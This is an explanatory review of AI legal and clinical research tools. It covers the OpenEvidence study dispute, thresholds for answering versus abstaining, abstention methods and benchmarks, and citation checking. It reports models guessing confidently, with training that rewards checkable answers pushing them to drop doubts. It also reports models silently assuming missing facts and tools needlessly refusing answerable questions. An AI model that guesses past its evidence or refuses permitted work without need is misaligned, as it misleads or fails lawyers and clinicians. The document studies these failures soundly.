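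The panel of doctors also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey, about 1.2%. Roughly half already had OpenEvidence accounts, and people who like a product may be more likely to answer emails from its maker. On accuracy, account holders favoured OpenEvidence by 34 points, but doctors without accounts still favoured it by 23, so familiarity with its style explains at most part of the lead.

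#### What the doctors' ratings of sources measured

OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was for source quality, at 38.8 points. The doctors in that analysis saw the answers without their citations, so that the references would not reveal which system had written them. They could judge only how well sourced an answer sounded, so the lead does not show that OpenEvidence's citations support its claims.

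A smaller group of 49 doctors did see the citations. In this group, OpenEvidence's lead on "verifiability", meaning how easy an answer is to check, was 60 points, compared with 26 for text alone. Few of these doctors can have checked much, because the median comparison across the study took 127 seconds, and in that time a doctor had to read two answers and rate them on five qualities. Agreement between doctors on verifiability was barely better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.09. The ratings suggest that visible citations make an answer look checkable. The *Nature Medicine* study did not compare citation quality, as one of its reviewers complained.

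### The dispute

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the *Nature Medicine* study and wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and an apology. Spichak's article describes the main objections and the researchers' response.

One objection was that the general models might have seen MedQA and HealthBench during training, since both are public. Daniel Nadler, a founder of the company, called this an "obvious data contamination issue". The reviewers had raised the same objection before publication, and the researchers concede in the article that they cannot rule out contamination. The objection is sound for those two tests but does not apply to the 100 questions from NYU clinicians, which had never been public. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi both considered those questions the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently, so doctors'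 overall impressions would tend to favour them.

The company also alleged a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said that the researchers had asked for API access to power an in-house medical AI that would compete with OpenEvidence, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the group stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the rules of its institution and the journal. He declined to comment further, and it is unclear from the public exchange whether those rules required more disclosure.

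If an interest in a rival product is a reason for caution, so is OpenEvidence's role in the other study. The company helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who completed it. Feng and colleagues disclosed this, and none of them is affiliated with the company. They also fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician who ran it did not know which system was which. The questions and graders came through OpenEvidence, and these safeguards do less to protect their selection than to protect the analysis. The data are public, so others can look for problems.

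The studies also accessed the products differently. The NYU researchers copied answers from the clinical tools' websites but queried the general models through APIs. A reviewer objected that a website can impose hidden instructions or cut answers short. The NYU team replied that the clinical tools offered them no API. Feng and colleagues used an API for OpenEvidence, partly to avoid formatting and truncation faults. The version they tested may therefore have had fewer of these problems than the one tested at NYU, though doctors normally use the website or app.

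UpToDate raised different objections: the NYU sample was small, outsiders could not reproduce it, and the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard". The last objection applies equally to Real-POCQi. In both studies, doctors judged answers without anyone first establishing the correct answer from the evidence. If two answers in Real-POCQi repeated the same outdated recommendation, a doctor who shared the mistake would have rated them equally accurate.

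In September 2026, OpenEvidence released three new models to American clinicians, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). Neither comparison covers these models. OpenEvidence also announced a perfect score on MedQA, one of the tests it had criticised in June.

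## When a research tool should decline to answer

Most tests of legal and clinical tools score the answers a tool gives. Whether the tool should have answered depends on how likely the answer was to be right and how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a right answer saves the user B, a wrong answer costs them C, and an abstention is worth nothing either way. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is more than zero only when

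p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer 30 minutes of research, and a wrong one adds 270 minutes of work correcting a brief and dealing with the consequences. The threshold for answering is then 270 ÷ 300, or 0.9. A tool that answered when it was only 80% likely to be right would add an average of 30 minutes per question to the lawyer's work.

*Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, long before language models. Medicine has its own version, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) attributes to Pauker and Kassirer. In that model, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula with H in place of C. *Piloting a new method to estimate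 action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may therefore treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in a test's instructions, so that a model can abstain when guessing would lower its expected score. At a threshold of 0.9, a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A tool can follow this rule without an exact probability, as long as it can reliably judge whether its answer clears the threshold.

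C is hard to estimate. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) knows of no study that has measured the cost of a wrong legal citation against that of a needless check. The ratio also varies, since the stakes differ between a person drafting their own first motion and a firm filing an appeal. Demir concludes that the lawyer or firm should choose the threshold, not the vendor. To do that, they need error rates for the particular task, because a tool that is 95% accurate on well-known rules may be far less accurate on 50-state surveys.

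### What a quick check changes

The harm from an error also depends on whether the user catches it. Suppose the lawyer spends one minute checking that each cited case exists. This catches a fabricated citation before it does any damage but misses a misgrounded one. Reading the case takes longer, say 15 minutes, and in this simple example catches both.

| Check | Type of error | Right answer saves | Wrong answer costs | Threshold |
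|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 30 minutes | 270 minutes | 90% |
| One-minute existence check | Fabricated citation | 29 minutes | 1 minute | 3% |
| One-minute existence check | Misgrounded citation | 29 minutes | 271 minutes | 90% |
| Reading the case for 15 minutes | Either | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 50% |

Retrieval makes fabricated citations rarer and misgrounded ones more common, so the quick check does little for a typical research tool. If nine in ten of a tool's errors are misgrounded citations, the threshold after the check is still 89%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also warns that checking only whether a case exists may miss unsupported claims.

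Reading every case uses up half of the time saved. The University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) proposes a stronger hypothesis, the "verification-value paradox", that the effort of checking grows with the efficiency gain and often leaves AI tools with negligible value. A reply in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the hypothesis has little new evidence behind it. In the example here, with a tool that is right 90% of the time, a lawyer who relies on the answers without reading the cases saves nothing on average, while one who reads every case saves 12 minutes per question. A slower check or a less accurate tool could erase that gain.

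### Model replies

A tool that cannot safely answer a question can often still tell the user something useful. Taranukhin and Shwartz list six things a reply can do: answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise, or abstain. One reply can combine several. The replies below are illustrations, with italics marking the details a tool would fill in.

| Situation | Model reply |
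|---|---|
| Nothing found | "This search found no decision on whether an electric scooter is a 'motor vehicle' under this insurance exclusion. It covered federal courts in North Carolina and the Fourth Circuit, in *database*, up to *date*, using *search terms*. It did not cover state courts." |
| Only contrary authority | "This search found no support for treating the return of collateral as the return of part of the loan. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *Robers v. United States* (2014)." |
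| Authority from another jurisdiction | "This search found no Fourth Circuit decision on the question. The Sixth Circuit decided it in *case and link*, which is persuasive but not binding in a North Carolina federal court." |
| False premise | "Justice Ginsburg did not dissent in *Obergefell*. She joined the majority. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito dissented." |
| Open legal question | "Appeals courts disagree, and this search found no Supreme Court or Fourth Circuit ruling. *Case A* supports your position and *case B* rejects it. Present the point as an argument, not as settled law." |
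| Indirect or low-certainty medical evidence | "There is very little evidence on antibiotics for pancreatitis in children. The paediatric guideline relies on studies of adults and describes that evidence as limited." |
| Outdated material | "The trials supporting sotrovimab for covid-19 predate the omicron variant. After poor laboratory results against omicron, the guideline panel recommended strongly against the drug." |
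| Missing patient facts | "The treatment dose of enoxaparin depends on weight and kidney function. What are the patient's weight and latest creatinine clearance?" |

In the *Robers* example, a reply that said only "no supporting authority found" would be true but would omit the decision that defeats the argument, and the lawyer would then learn of it from the other side. The reply should also mention any disagreement between courts. Taranukhin and Shwartz would credit a model for identifying the conflict and penalise it for presenting a contested argument as settled. They accept that a lawyer may argue for a change in the law, as long as the answer describes the current law accurately and discloses contrary authority.

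The reply about enoxaparin asks for two specific facts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) uses a looser standard and counts a reply to an incomplete question as appropriate if it acknowledges the gap, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification. All three avoid false confidence, but a general statement of uncertainty leaves the doctor to work out what is missing. *KnowGuard* (2025) similarly argues that a system should look for the specific evidence it lacks instead of only estimating its confidence.

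### Why "no case found" must say what was searched

An insurance lawyer would immediately see that the scooter search left out the courts most likely to have decided the question, because state law normally governs how courts read an insurance policy. If the reply had said only "no case found", the lawyer might have concluded that the question was open.

Even a search of the right courts can miss decisions that the database lacks. *Missing Decisions* (2021) found that in most federal circuits, at least a quarter of the appeals that the courts reported deciding on the merits never reached Westlaw or Lexis. Most of the missing decisions were unpublished. Such decisions usually do not bind later courts, but lawyers may cite them. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that some of the missing rulings are on PACER, the federal courts' public records system. A lawyer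 can retrieve them there by docket number, but must already know that the case exists.

Medical databases have similar gaps. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) examined searches for 58 published reviews. Searches of MEDLINE, the main US index of biomedical articles, found 78.8% of the relevant references retrieved by all the database searches combined. Combining MEDLINE with Embase, Web of Science and Google Scholar raised this to 98.3%. About one in six references turned up in only one database.

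These figures show roughly how much an empty result proves. Suppose there is an even chance that one relevant study exists. An empty result lowers that chance to about 17% if the search would find such a study 79% of the time, and to about 2% if it would find it 98% of the time. Bramer, an information specialist, designed the searches in the study, but they missed another 84 references that the reviewers found by other means. An AI tool's automatic search may well miss more, including studies that its database contains. A useful reply therefore gives the collections, dates and search terms, and whether the tool searched full texts or only abstracts.

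### Grading medical evidence instead of withholding it

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. A low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, but there is still an estimate to report. Guideline panels often have to base recommendations on such evidence because patients still need treatment.

The answer-or-abstain rule uses the probability that a statement is right, which is different from GRADE certainty. A tool might be only 60% likely to be right in stating that antibiotics help children with pancreatitis, but 95% likely to be right in stating that the evidence comes mainly from adults. With a threshold of 90%, it should withhold the first statement and give the second. The answer meets the threshold only with that qualification, so a tool that drops it to sound more helpful has changed the claim.

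A good medical reply also gives the reason for a low rating. If the problem is indirectness, a doctor can judge whether the patient resembles the people in the studies. Knowing more about the patient will not help if the problem is imprecision, meaning that too few people took part to estimate the effect precisely. The reply should also distinguish "no trials found" from "trials found no benefit", because only the second is evidence about the treatment.

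A GRADE rating covers a whole body of evidence on a particular outcome, so a tool that has retrieved two abstracts should not invent a rating from them. It can quote a guideline panel's rating, with the date, or describe the studies and report that it found no formal rating. The strength of a recommendation is a different judgement, so the tool should report it separately.

### The cost of declining too often

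A tool could avoid every false citation by never answering. But if a right answer saves the user 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 270, nine needless abstentions lose as much time as one error. In Demir's experiment, models had to pick the holding for which a court had cited a case, or say that none of the options fitted. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the items to a person.

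The basic rule also assumes that an abstention is worth zero. If it is worth A, the threshold becomes

(C + A) ÷ (B + C)

In urgent care, A can be negative because a doctor who gets no help must still act, and delay may harm the patient. This lowers the threshold. But a doctor in a hurry also has less time to check the answer, so an error is more likely to cause harm, which raises the threshold. A short answer next to the exact passage it relies on would help with both problems.

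A can also be negative if the user takes the question to a less careful tool. Suppose a lawyer then relies, without checking, on a general chatbot that is right 70% of the time. The lawyer loses 60 minutes on average, so the research tool's threshold falls from 90% to 70%, which is the chatbot's accuracy. If errors are equally harmful on both tools, the research tool should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the tool the user would try next. Vendors could use this argument to excuse a lot of guessing, so it needs evidence of what users do when a tool declines to answer.

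That evidence is indirect, because these studies concern ordinary searching and not what people do after an AI tool declines. Lawyers interviewed for *Lexplorer* (2026) often searched with Google instead of a legal database. Doctors in *Physicians' information-seeking, appraising, and clinical decision-making practices for drug prescriptions* also described quick Google searches during appointments. *Clinical questions in primary care* (Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians look for answers to fewer than half of the questions that arise with patients, partly because they doubt that a search will find an answer. A tool that often returns no answer could reinforce that doubt.

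Constant warnings carry a similar risk. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups at the Texas Medical Center, where a clinician said that everybody hated the hospital software's sepsis alerts and had worked out what to click to get past them. Users may likewise learn to ignore a caution attached to every research answer.

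### Partial answers and ranked leads

A research tool can avoid many needless abstentions by applying the threshold to each claim instead of the whole answer. If a tenant asks how long they have to sue over broken heating, the tool can explain how to request repairs and ask where the tenant lives before giving a deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz would limit the credit for a blanket refusal when a narrower answer was available, and would give no credit for handling a high-risk question if the reply stated an unsupported deadline as settled law.

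A tool can also show sources without drawing a conclusion from them. New Jersey's public defender office chose this approach after experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. Stammbach and colleagues report that 66% of the outputs had problems, including false citations, missed legal nuance and irrelevant material. The office's search tool returns passages from past briefs. A language model summarises the issue and facts of each brief but does not write new arguments or citations. When defenders rated passages in later tests, they judged about two thirds relevant.

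Leads can be useful at much lower probabilities than answers. If a good lead saves 20 minutes and a bad one takes 2 minutes to dismiss, the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. Providing leads also makes abstaining more valuable. If the leads save 10 minutes on average, A is 10 and the threshold for a full answer rises from 90% to 93%.

The drawback is that the user still has to read the sources, and a ranked list has a first result even when nothing in it is relevant. When no result decides the question, the tool should display a notice, because a hurried lawyer may otherwise treat the top result as the answer.

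### What lawyers, clinicians and librarians ask for

Lawyers mostly describe AI as a way to start their research. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) all stressed human verification. One used AI to "kickstart" research and find terms for further searches, and would always check the references. A participant in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) said the risk of hallucination made a full skim "unavoidable" and that they would trust the output more if they could supply and control the database.

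Lawyers and medical researchers also worry about what a search has missed. The lawyers in *Lexplorer* distrusted legal databases partly because documents were missing. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), one researcher never relied on a single AI tool for fear of missing studies, and another stopped using AI to find literature after it invented too many sources.

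Criminal Law Library Blog's *AI and the law justice information professional* asks for "method transparency", an account of how a tool generated a result and what it excluded. A post from ILTA (2026), a legal technology association, says that research skill includes knowing when to switch sources and when further digging will not change the answer. A tool that states what it searched gives researchers the information to make those decisions.

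Clinicians want fast answers, but they also want to know how far to trust them. *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource* argues that too little confidence in an answer harms care, as does too much. In the Texas focus groups, one clinician tried OpenEvidence on various questions to learn which kinds to trust it with. Another comment, that users have to decide "how much are we willing to be wrong", was about software that predicts patients' risks but applies equally to research tools. Participants trusted OpenEvidence because it gave citations and, in their view, did not hallucinate like ChatGPT. But real citations do not guarantee that the sources support the answer, and only two clinicians took part in the session on how people use AI.

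Professionals do not always check sources as carefully as they say they want to. *Assessing How Healthcare Providers Find Information Regarding the Benefits and Harms* surveyed 124 healthcare providers and found that only a third reported traditional critical appraisal of evidence, and many judged a source by its reputation. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers already cite lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations. A tool designed for a user who reads every source will therefore set its threshold for answering too low for many of its users.

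## How tools are made to abstain, and how well it works

To apply a threshold for answering, a tool needs some sign of how likely its answer is to be right. Developers look for one in the search results, in the draft answer or in the model's own behaviour. No sign is perfect, so every tool lets some wrong answers through and withholds some right ones. Two measures describe the outcome:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

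selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

### Why the refusal rate is not enough

Suppose a tool drafts 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. It gives each answer a confidence score and shows only those that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
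| Moderate | 72 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| Strict | 48 | 2 | 32 | 50% | 4% |

Moving from the moderate threshold to the strict one removes six errors but also 24 right answers. If a right answer saves the user 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 270, the strict threshold is the best of the three and the moderate one saves no time overall. If a wrong answer wastes only 30 minutes, the moderate threshold is best.

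The strict tool declines half of the questions. A tool that declined half at random would show about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its selective risk would still be 20%. Although both tools have the same refusal rate, only the strict one is more likely to decline a bad draft than a good one.

Something close to random refusal happens in practice. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant called Munin, which a laboratory can run on its own computers with its own collection of papers. They put 199 biology questions to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in four ways:

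| Set-up | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96% | 60% | 39 |
| Five search results pasted into the prompt | 50% | 58% | 21 |
| Munin, local papers only | 72% | 8% | 66 |
| Munin with web access | 93% | 5% | 87 |

With five search results in the prompt, the model declined half of the questions, but its answers to the rest were hardly more reliable than before. When the abstracts lacked the answer, it tended to decline, even on questions it would have answered correctly from memory. Munin lets the model search repeatedly and read full papers before it answers. This extra research reduced errors far more than declining did, and it gave the model less reason to decline.

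### Seven methods

The methods differ in what they examine, and each has a typical way of failing.

| Method | Input | The tool abstains when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in the prompt | The question, plus an instruction or option to abstain | The model chooses to | The model answers anyway |
| Minimum retrieval score | Similarity between the question and the best passage | The score is too low | A wrong passage with similar wording scores well |
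| A passage for every claim | The draft and its citations | A claim has no retrieved passage attached | The attached passage does not support the claim |
| A second model as checker | Each claim and its cited passage | The checker finds too little support | The checker rejects good answers or passes bad ones |
| Agreement across answers | Several answers to the same question | The answers differ | The model repeats the same mistake |
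| Calibrated or conformal threshold | The model's probabilities, adjusted on questions with known answers | No single answer is probable enough | New questions differ from the ones used for adjustment |
| Training | Rewards for answers and for admitting uncertainty | The trained model chooses to | The rewards favour guessing |

#### Permission to abstain

Adding permission to abstain to a prompt is easy. Naboulsi's instruction to admit uncertainty mainly made models leave out citations, but a more detailed prompt can do better. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) described to models the kinds of question they should not answer directly. The models then abstained more often when they should have, with little increase in needless abstention.

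Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested how models respond when multiple-choice medical questions include an option to abstain. In some versions, they also had a language model delete details that the question depended on. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty more than deleting the details did. This is worrying because a doctor needs the tool to react to missing facts.

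Human reviewers then judged a sample of the questions with missing details and thought abstention was appropriate in 77.55% of them. The model abstained on 13.16% of those (its recall), and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate (its precision). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, in which the model abstained on five of the 38 that called for it and two of the 11 that did not. By those counts, it was no more likely to abstain when it should than when it shouldn't, although 11 questions are too few for a firm conclusion.

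Similarly, the Munin developers twice failed to fix an abstention problem by changing the prompt, then fixed it with a rule in the program code.

#### A minimum retrieval score and a rule about citations

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) combines these two methods in a system for American tax guidance. The system searches 298 federal, California and New York documents and abstains if the best passage is not similar enough to the question. Otherwise, a small language model writes an answer in which every paragraph must cite a document, page and passage. A program checks the format and triggers a rewrite if a citation is missing. If the rewrites also fail, the system abstains.

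All answers to the 55 test questions had citations in the required format, and the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases. The other 5.5% were misgrounded citations, which a format check cannot catch. Unsupported claims appeared in 1.8% of cases. If each case was one question, that is a single case, so one more would have doubled the rate.

The system abstained on 88.0% of the questions whose answers were not in the documents. Shanivendra did not run a version without the safeguards on the same questions, so the test cannot show how much they helped.

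For most answerable questions, the best passage had a similarity score above 0.55, where 1 is the closest possible match. Another developer cannot simply copy such a number. When the Munin team set a cut-off for papers found outside the local collection, all the candidates in their sample scored between 0.57 and 0.77, so a cut-off of 0.55 would have accepted all of them. Fischer and colleagues warn that anyone who changes the search model or the subject has to set the value again.

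#### A second model as checker

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker to a system that answers legal questions. A model drafts an answer from eight retrieved passages. A second copy of the model, which has no access to the first copy's reasoning, then compares each claim with the passage cited for it.

In one test, a draft stated that a marketing agreement did not address the ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about sharing revenue. The checker flagged the claim as unsupported. Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims for comparison. The checker flagged 88% of the claims they considered under-supported. Of all the claims it flagged, they also considered 80% under-supported.

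Even so, GANDR released the answer about the marketing agreement with the warning attached. It decides whether to release an answer by checking the answer's structure, and does not rely on the checker's verdict. When the researchers made release depend on a verification score of 0.95, the system failed 92.7% of its runs, and repeated rewriting made the drafts worse. The share of answers with the right conclusion and traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

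If the score is the share of claims that the checker accepts, a single rejected claim blocks any answer with fewer than 20 claims. Since a fifth of the flags were wrong, many answers would be blocked needlessly. Removing or marking the flagged claims and showing the rest would waste much less.

#### Agreement and calibrated confidence

When Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, both errors and right answers fell. GANDR's results suggest that the loss of right answers could be large in law. The system gave a right and traceable answer to 70.8% of questions in a single run, but it did so in all five runs, with equivalent conclusions each time, for only 46.0%. A rule that required five matching answers could therefore have withheld about a third of the right ones.

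Comparing answers for agreement also fails to catch errors caused by a bad search. If the search returns the same misleading passage every time, as it might for the fictional Judge Wilgarten, five answers can agree and all be wrong.

Conformal prediction, the method that Machcha and colleagues used to measure uncertainty, starts from questions with known answers. For each question, the developer records how much probability the model gave to the right option. The developer then picks a cut-off low enough to keep the right option about 90% of the time. On a new question, the model keeps every option above the cut-off. A tool can answer if one option remains and abstain if several do.

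The remaining options are guaranteed to include the right one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new questions resemble the old ones. That rate need not hold for the questions where only one option remains. Suppose one option remains for 60 of 100 questions and several remain for the other 40. If the ten permitted misses all fall among the 60, the selective risk is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

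Machcha and colleagues generally found that accuracy was lower when more options remained, which supports using the number of remaining options as a warning sign, though GPT-4.1 was an exception in some settings. The larger obstacle for research tools is that a legal memo has no fixed list of options. OpenAI also does not reveal the probabilities of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so outside developers cannot apply the method to them directly.

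Repeated answers and probabilities measure a model's confidence, but a model can be confident in an answer that its documents do not support. *Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly criticizes most research on abstention for ignoring how the supplied evidence affects the answer.

#### Training

Training can make a model more or less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have, even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer omitted. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for checkable correct answers during training biases them towards definite replies. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers select for guessing.

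The damage need not be permanent. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it did not get right, down from 92% for the previous model, while its accuracy rose slightly. The result does not show which part of the training reduced the guessing.

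### AbstentionBench and later tests

*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out a necessary fact, as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or answers only part of the question.

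The models' recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did barely better than small ones. A small language model did the scoring and matched human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences between models may not be real. The paper called abstention an "unsolved problem" in 2025, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are long out of date.

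*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) later applied a version of the scoring method to models that can search, which work more like research tools.

There is less direct evidence for law than for medicine. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer often leave out important facts because they do not know which facts matter. It cites a general experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which models silently assumed the missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. A model could easily make the same mistake with the question about the appeal deadline.

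### Removing the document that holds the answer

Unanswerable questions test whether a model can spot a flaw in the question, but research tools more often receive sound questions that their collections cannot answer. Fischer and colleagues tested the second case by asking Munin 50 questions twice, once with the source papers in its collection and once after removing them. They switched off web access so that Munin could not find the papers elsewhere.

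| Model | Abstained, paper present | Abstained, paper removed | Correctly abstained after removal, among questions first answered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30% | 86% | 28 of 32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 24 of 27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 16 of 20 |

The last column shows that the system usually abstained when its evidence was missing. Across the three models, it answered four of those 79 questions wrongly and five correctly, using related papers or memory. Two other responses could not be classified.

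In the column for papers that were present, Qwen3.8 declined 21 of the 50 questions even though the answer was in the collection. A test that only removed documents would have missed these refusals and made the system look better than it was.

The researchers also asked about 100 papers that do not exist. The two Qwen models refused 98 and 100 of these requests. gpt-oss-20b refused 72, and in most of the other cases it stopped without writing an answer. None of the models cited a paper from the collection as if it were the nonexistent one. The count of "confabulated local citations" covers only that error, so an invented identifier that matched nothing in the collection would not be counted.

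These results come from one system with a biology collection. A legal database contains many more near-matches, such as decisions on the same point from other courts, so withholding the controlling case would probably be a harder test.

### How often current general models guess

Artificial Analysis runs the most current comparison, a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, whose subjects include law and health. It defines the "hallucination rate" as

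wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, updated in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

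A rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40.

The firm also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For some models, this makes it possible to estimate coverage and selective risk. The estimates below treat partial answers as not attempted.

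| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Coverage | 63% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. If each error loses a lawyer the same 270 minutes, Carbon would save time overall, while Fable 5.1 would waste a great deal.

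A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only a billion parameters.

Progress has still been quick. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Carbon scored 54 even though the firm had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

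The results describe what models can recall, so they do not apply directly to a tool that searches a legal or medical collection. They matter when the search finds nothing useful and the model can answer from memory instead.

### When OpenEvidence declines

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined abstention in a commercial clinical product. They gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts, based on 30 clinical scenarios, asking how urgently patients needed care. Each scenario had one version with only the symptoms and another that added objective data.

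OpenEvidence declined to give a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses (6.8%). In all 65, the patient was described only by symptoms, and the correct level was home or routine care. Half of the prompts described clear cases. The tool gave a recommendation in 449 of those 480, a coverage of about 94%, and 71.3% of those recommendations were right, so its selective risk was about 29%.

Many of the errors were on the cautious side. OpenEvidence recommended care that was too urgent for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home. It underestimated 12.5% of the emergencies, while ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated 51.6% in an earlier run of the same test.

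OpenEvidence declined to answer in some milder cases but never in emergencies described by symptoms alone, where errors would do the most harm. In those emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough 25% of the time. Adding objective data to the prompt reduced that figure to zero. Asking for those data, or sending the patient to emergency care until the data were available, would have been much more useful in these emergencies than in the milder cases.

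Declining may still have been right in some of the 65 cases, because the symptoms alone did not justify a firm answer. Jia and colleagues recommend counting these refusals separately and studying their clinical effects, because a refusal differs from both a correct recommendation and a wrong one.

For legal products, the available abstention counts also come from outside testers (the Stanford researchers and Vals AI), and neither separates justified abstentions from needless ones. A law firm or hospital choosing a tool should ask the vendor for coverage and selective risk on the same set of questions, and for separate results on questions that cannot be answered from the tool's collection.

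## Checking citations before and after they are used

Every method of abstention lets some bad citations through, so someone still has to check the citations that reach a draft. A full check has seven steps. The table applies them to a citation of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, 371 (3d Cir. 1993), for a quotation about analysing statements in context. The quotation is on page 364, but *Is this Citation on Point?* changed the page number to 371 to test whether language models would detect the error.

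| Step | In the example | Who does it well |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the reference | Separate the case name, the volume and first page, and the cited page | Software, if the text is clean |
| Look it up | Volume 7 has a decision that starts on page 357 | Software, if the database holds the case |
| Match the details | The name, court and year agree with the record | Software |
| Open the source | Get the full opinion | Software, unless it is behind a paywall |
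| Find the passage | Turn to page 371, which is about competition among Atlantic City casinos | Software, if the copy has page numbers |
| Compare it with the claim | The quoted words are not there | Software for exact quotations, a reader for the rest |
| Confirm that it still stands | Look for later decisions that reverse or limit it | A commercial database finds candidates, and a reader judges them |

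A medical reference goes through the same steps, with a DOI in place of the volume and page. The last step is to look for retractions and newer evidence. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes an automated check of 1,212 references in 24 published papers. The check found one retracted article and three to five fabricated references.

### A test on legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts, to measure how well AI can do this work. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The researchers planted five types of error in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are case summaries written by language models, and all but 42 misstate the case.

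Five models worked through 390 of the texts as agents, choosing their own searches one step at a time, up to a limit of 30. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Opus 4.8.

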